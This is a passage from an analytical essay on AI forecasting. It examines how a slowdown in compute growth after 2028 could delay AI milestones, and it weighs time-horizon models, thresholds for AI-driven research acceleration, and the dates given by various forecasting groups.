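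The years of fast compute growth may also fall in the part of the range she thought most likely. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective every year, Nesov's 2028 run of 2e28 FLOP is equivalent to 1.3e32 FLOP with the 2020 algorithms her estimates assume, just above the center of her short-horizon anchor. His 2031 run is equivalent to 3.9e34 FLOP, close to the center of the medium-horizon anchor. This would favour an early date, but it relies on anchors that nobody has verified, and on algorithms improving as fast for the remaining hard tasks as they have for benchmarks.

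The even spread doesn't work at all if AI is missing something other than compute. Todd acknowledges the view that AI can't learn most jobs until it can keep learning as it works, and that this will take a bigger breakthrough than the usual improvements. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists 14 common mistakes, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing (steady improvement by small steps). If progress depends on an unusual idea, when that idea arrives depends more on how many people are looking for it and for how long than on the size of the largest training run. Todd thinks advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) occur about once a decade. If such an advance is needed, the yearly chance would be lower before 2028 than in the table, but it would also fall less afterwards.

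The table also leaves out better algorithms. If each order of magnitude of effective compute brings a 10% chance of arrival, and algorithms keep tripling the value of compute each year, the yearly chance falls from 11% to 6% when compute growth slows from 3.9 to 1.4 times a year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the chance falls to under 3%. How much a compute slowdown delays arrival therefore depends heavily on whether it also slows algorithmic progress.

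### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it does. They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and use two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments:

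dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find. With β above zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, developers have to keep increasing E, and in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E in logarithmic terms. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, then:

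growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at steady rates, so s must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth slowed from 3.9 to 1.4 times a year, its logarithmic growth rate would be divided by four, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 28 months.

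To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that differ in compute but hardly at all in algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The value of s was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

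This supports the first equation but not the second, which contributes more to the delays. The second equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it excludes by assumption any runaway improvement through software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a version with human researchers, in which OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the two- to threefold annual staff growth that other estimates give for the leading labs, the cut would be nearer 40%.

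The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. Compute growth follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

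Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The delays also grow if s declines as models get larger, and the slight flattening in the data is weak evidence that it does. In that case, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

The time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, which is faster than the model predicts. Under the proportional rule, that pace would have required research compute to grow almost 11-fold a year, far faster than the leading labs' compute has grown. The most likely explanation is the arrival of RL for reasoning, a one-time gain that the equations don't include. The faster growth makes the 2033 date look too late. By September 2026 the leading models had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability, only 3.4 doublings short of a working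 month of about 167 hours. Those doublings would take two years even at the old pace of seven months each, so models could reach the milestone before a slowdown matters much. A slowdown is more likely to delay the same milestone at 80% reliability, where the time horizon is three hours. Reaching a month from there takes almost six doublings, which would last until early 2030 at the old pace.

### Why progress would slow later than compute

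A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers would still be catching up with the hardware they already had, because they need time to learn to use much larger clusters, avoid failed runs and find enough data. Researchers also take a while to exhaust the useful experiments they can do with a fixed stock of chips. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed.

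Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth, but their second equation implies a lag. Suppose λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that they cite, and λ is 1, which is a guess. If compute growth then drops from 3.9x to 1.4x a year, the rate of algorithmic progress falls halfway to its new level in about eight months and 90% of the way in three and a half years. If λ is 0.5, both take twice as long. Training and releasing a model adds further delay.

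The lag strengthens the case for an early arrival. In the illustration with 10% per order of magnitude, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is 16% if the yearly chance drops as soon as compute growth does in 2029. If the lag kept the yearly chance at the full 6% until the end of 2031, the chance of arrival by then would be 27%. The lag would also make the slowdown hard to notice, since a forecaster in 2030 could see benchmark scores rising on trend after the fast compute growth that produced them had ended.

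### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument against expecting these delays is that enough automated research could make up for slower growth in hardware. Davidson's model includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI. Todd thinks such a loop could produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

The labs published several measures of automation in 2026, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bring together.

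| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | About 4x, with Mythos Preview |
| Code merged per engineer per day, reported by Anthropic | Up about 8x between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human researcher | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for its internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months |

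These measures all suggest more automation, but none shows how much faster research is going. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas. Surveys of people's own productivity are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half their time, making it four times as fast makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast.

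Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The last quantity is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which ten times the compute adds about 15 points. On the assumption that better algorithms count the same as more compute, its value is 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, one point leads to 15% more research effort, which makes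 algorithms about 15% more efficient and adds roughly another point.

One estimate puts the actual effect at no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive over those 16 points. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that AI tools make the labs' coders only about twice as productive, which would put the gain at about 4% per point.

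The 9% is below the 15% threshold, but the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, the return to research would double and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for coding agents suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithms aren't improving proportionally faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

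The feedback is also getting stronger. In Anthropic's surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. If the best score on the index rose at a rate of 14 to 18 points a year over those months, the speed-up grew 12–15% per point, close to the threshold. These figures cover only coding, so the speed-up for research as a whole is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but don't rule out that it could become so in the near future.

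Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might be short. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model development much more than others. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI eliminates almost all of the compute that one of them needs, total compute falls by about half, and any large further reduction has to come from the other process. The gains might also be limited to fields where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and do little for the less well-defined work that makes up most jobs.

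### Whether research itself needs growing compute

Researchers disagree about whether automated researchers could make much progress on a fixed number of chips. AI companies test ideas by training models. If each new idea needs an experiment, a million automated researchers with the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones, and make the training software more efficient, which would free chips for more experiments.

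Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers is a middle case, in which labour accounts for two thirds of research effort and compute for one third. Ten times the labour on the same chips then yields 4.7 times the research effort. If labour and compute were strict complements, like drivers and trucks, the extra labour would add nothing.

Even under the middle position, automation would have to add a lot of research labour to offset the slowdown, because slower hardware growth affects final training runs as well as experiments. If compute growth falls from 3.9 to 1.4 times a year, the yearly growth factor for research labour has to be about eight times larger to keep effective compute on its old path. Labour that had been doubling every year, for example, would have to grow about 16-fold. The coding gain in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which is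 sevenfold when annualized. To nearly make up for the slowdown, that pace would have to continue for years and extend to all research work.

Larger training runs may also be necessary for better algorithms to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements, in other words, help mainly when a developer has a lot of compute. They illustrate the extreme case with this formula, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

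ability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithmic quality (A) and training compute (T) are both 100, ability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase it until T rises too. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for a larger cluster. The real relationship is surely less strict, but even a weaker version of it would mean that past estimates of algorithmic progress overstate what research could achieve on fixed hardware.

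There is no good measurement of how far labour can replace compute. In an earlier study, Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but reached no firm result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

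Even with enough chips, there might be a limit to how fast research can go. An Epoch AI report from July 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that limits on working in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated AI research. Millions of virtual researchers can try many ideas at once, but some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

### How forecasters treat the years after 2028

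The AI Futures Project's forecast, which has the earliest dates of the detailed forecasts, already assumes that compute growth will slow. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Todd reports that the group expects AI to be better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after the automated coder.

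The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and then calculated when developers would have that much. A reply from the AI Futures Project explains that growth in compute and human labour slows in later years, which stretches out the late end of the forecast. Europe 2031 says the assumptions in its compute forecast match the group's forthcoming work. That forecast has growth in the world's AI compute falling from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of advanced lithography machines. This is an even sharper slowdown than Nesov's.

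Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, by contrast, argues that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030, and probably will. It names a change in investor sentiment as one of the more credible reasons the trends might break earlier. The forecasts of a slowdown also rest partly on investors refusing ever larger bills, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

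The slowest dates come from surveys of AI researchers, which don't model compute. Sarma and colleagues contrast compute-based models, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s, with a survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The respondents answered in 2023, before reasoning models and coding agents, and their median was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. They put the full automation of labour at 2116, although a machine that can do every task could in principle do every job. Because their answers to similar questions differ so much, they are weak evidence for any date.

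Opinions differ as widely on automation. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. The questions are different and Clark had seen nine more months of progress, but he also works for a company that is trying to build such a system.

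The AI Futures Project predicts early dates because it expects models to be close to the automated coder before compute growth slows much, and expects AI to speed up the remaining research. An error in its estimate of the compute required would matter more if it were discovered later, when compute is growing more slowly. If an automated coder needs ten times more compute than the group assumes, the delay is less than two years while compute grows 3.9 times a year. If growth has slowed to 1.25 times a year, hardware alone would take ten years to close the gap, and most of the tenfold gain would have to come from better algorithms.
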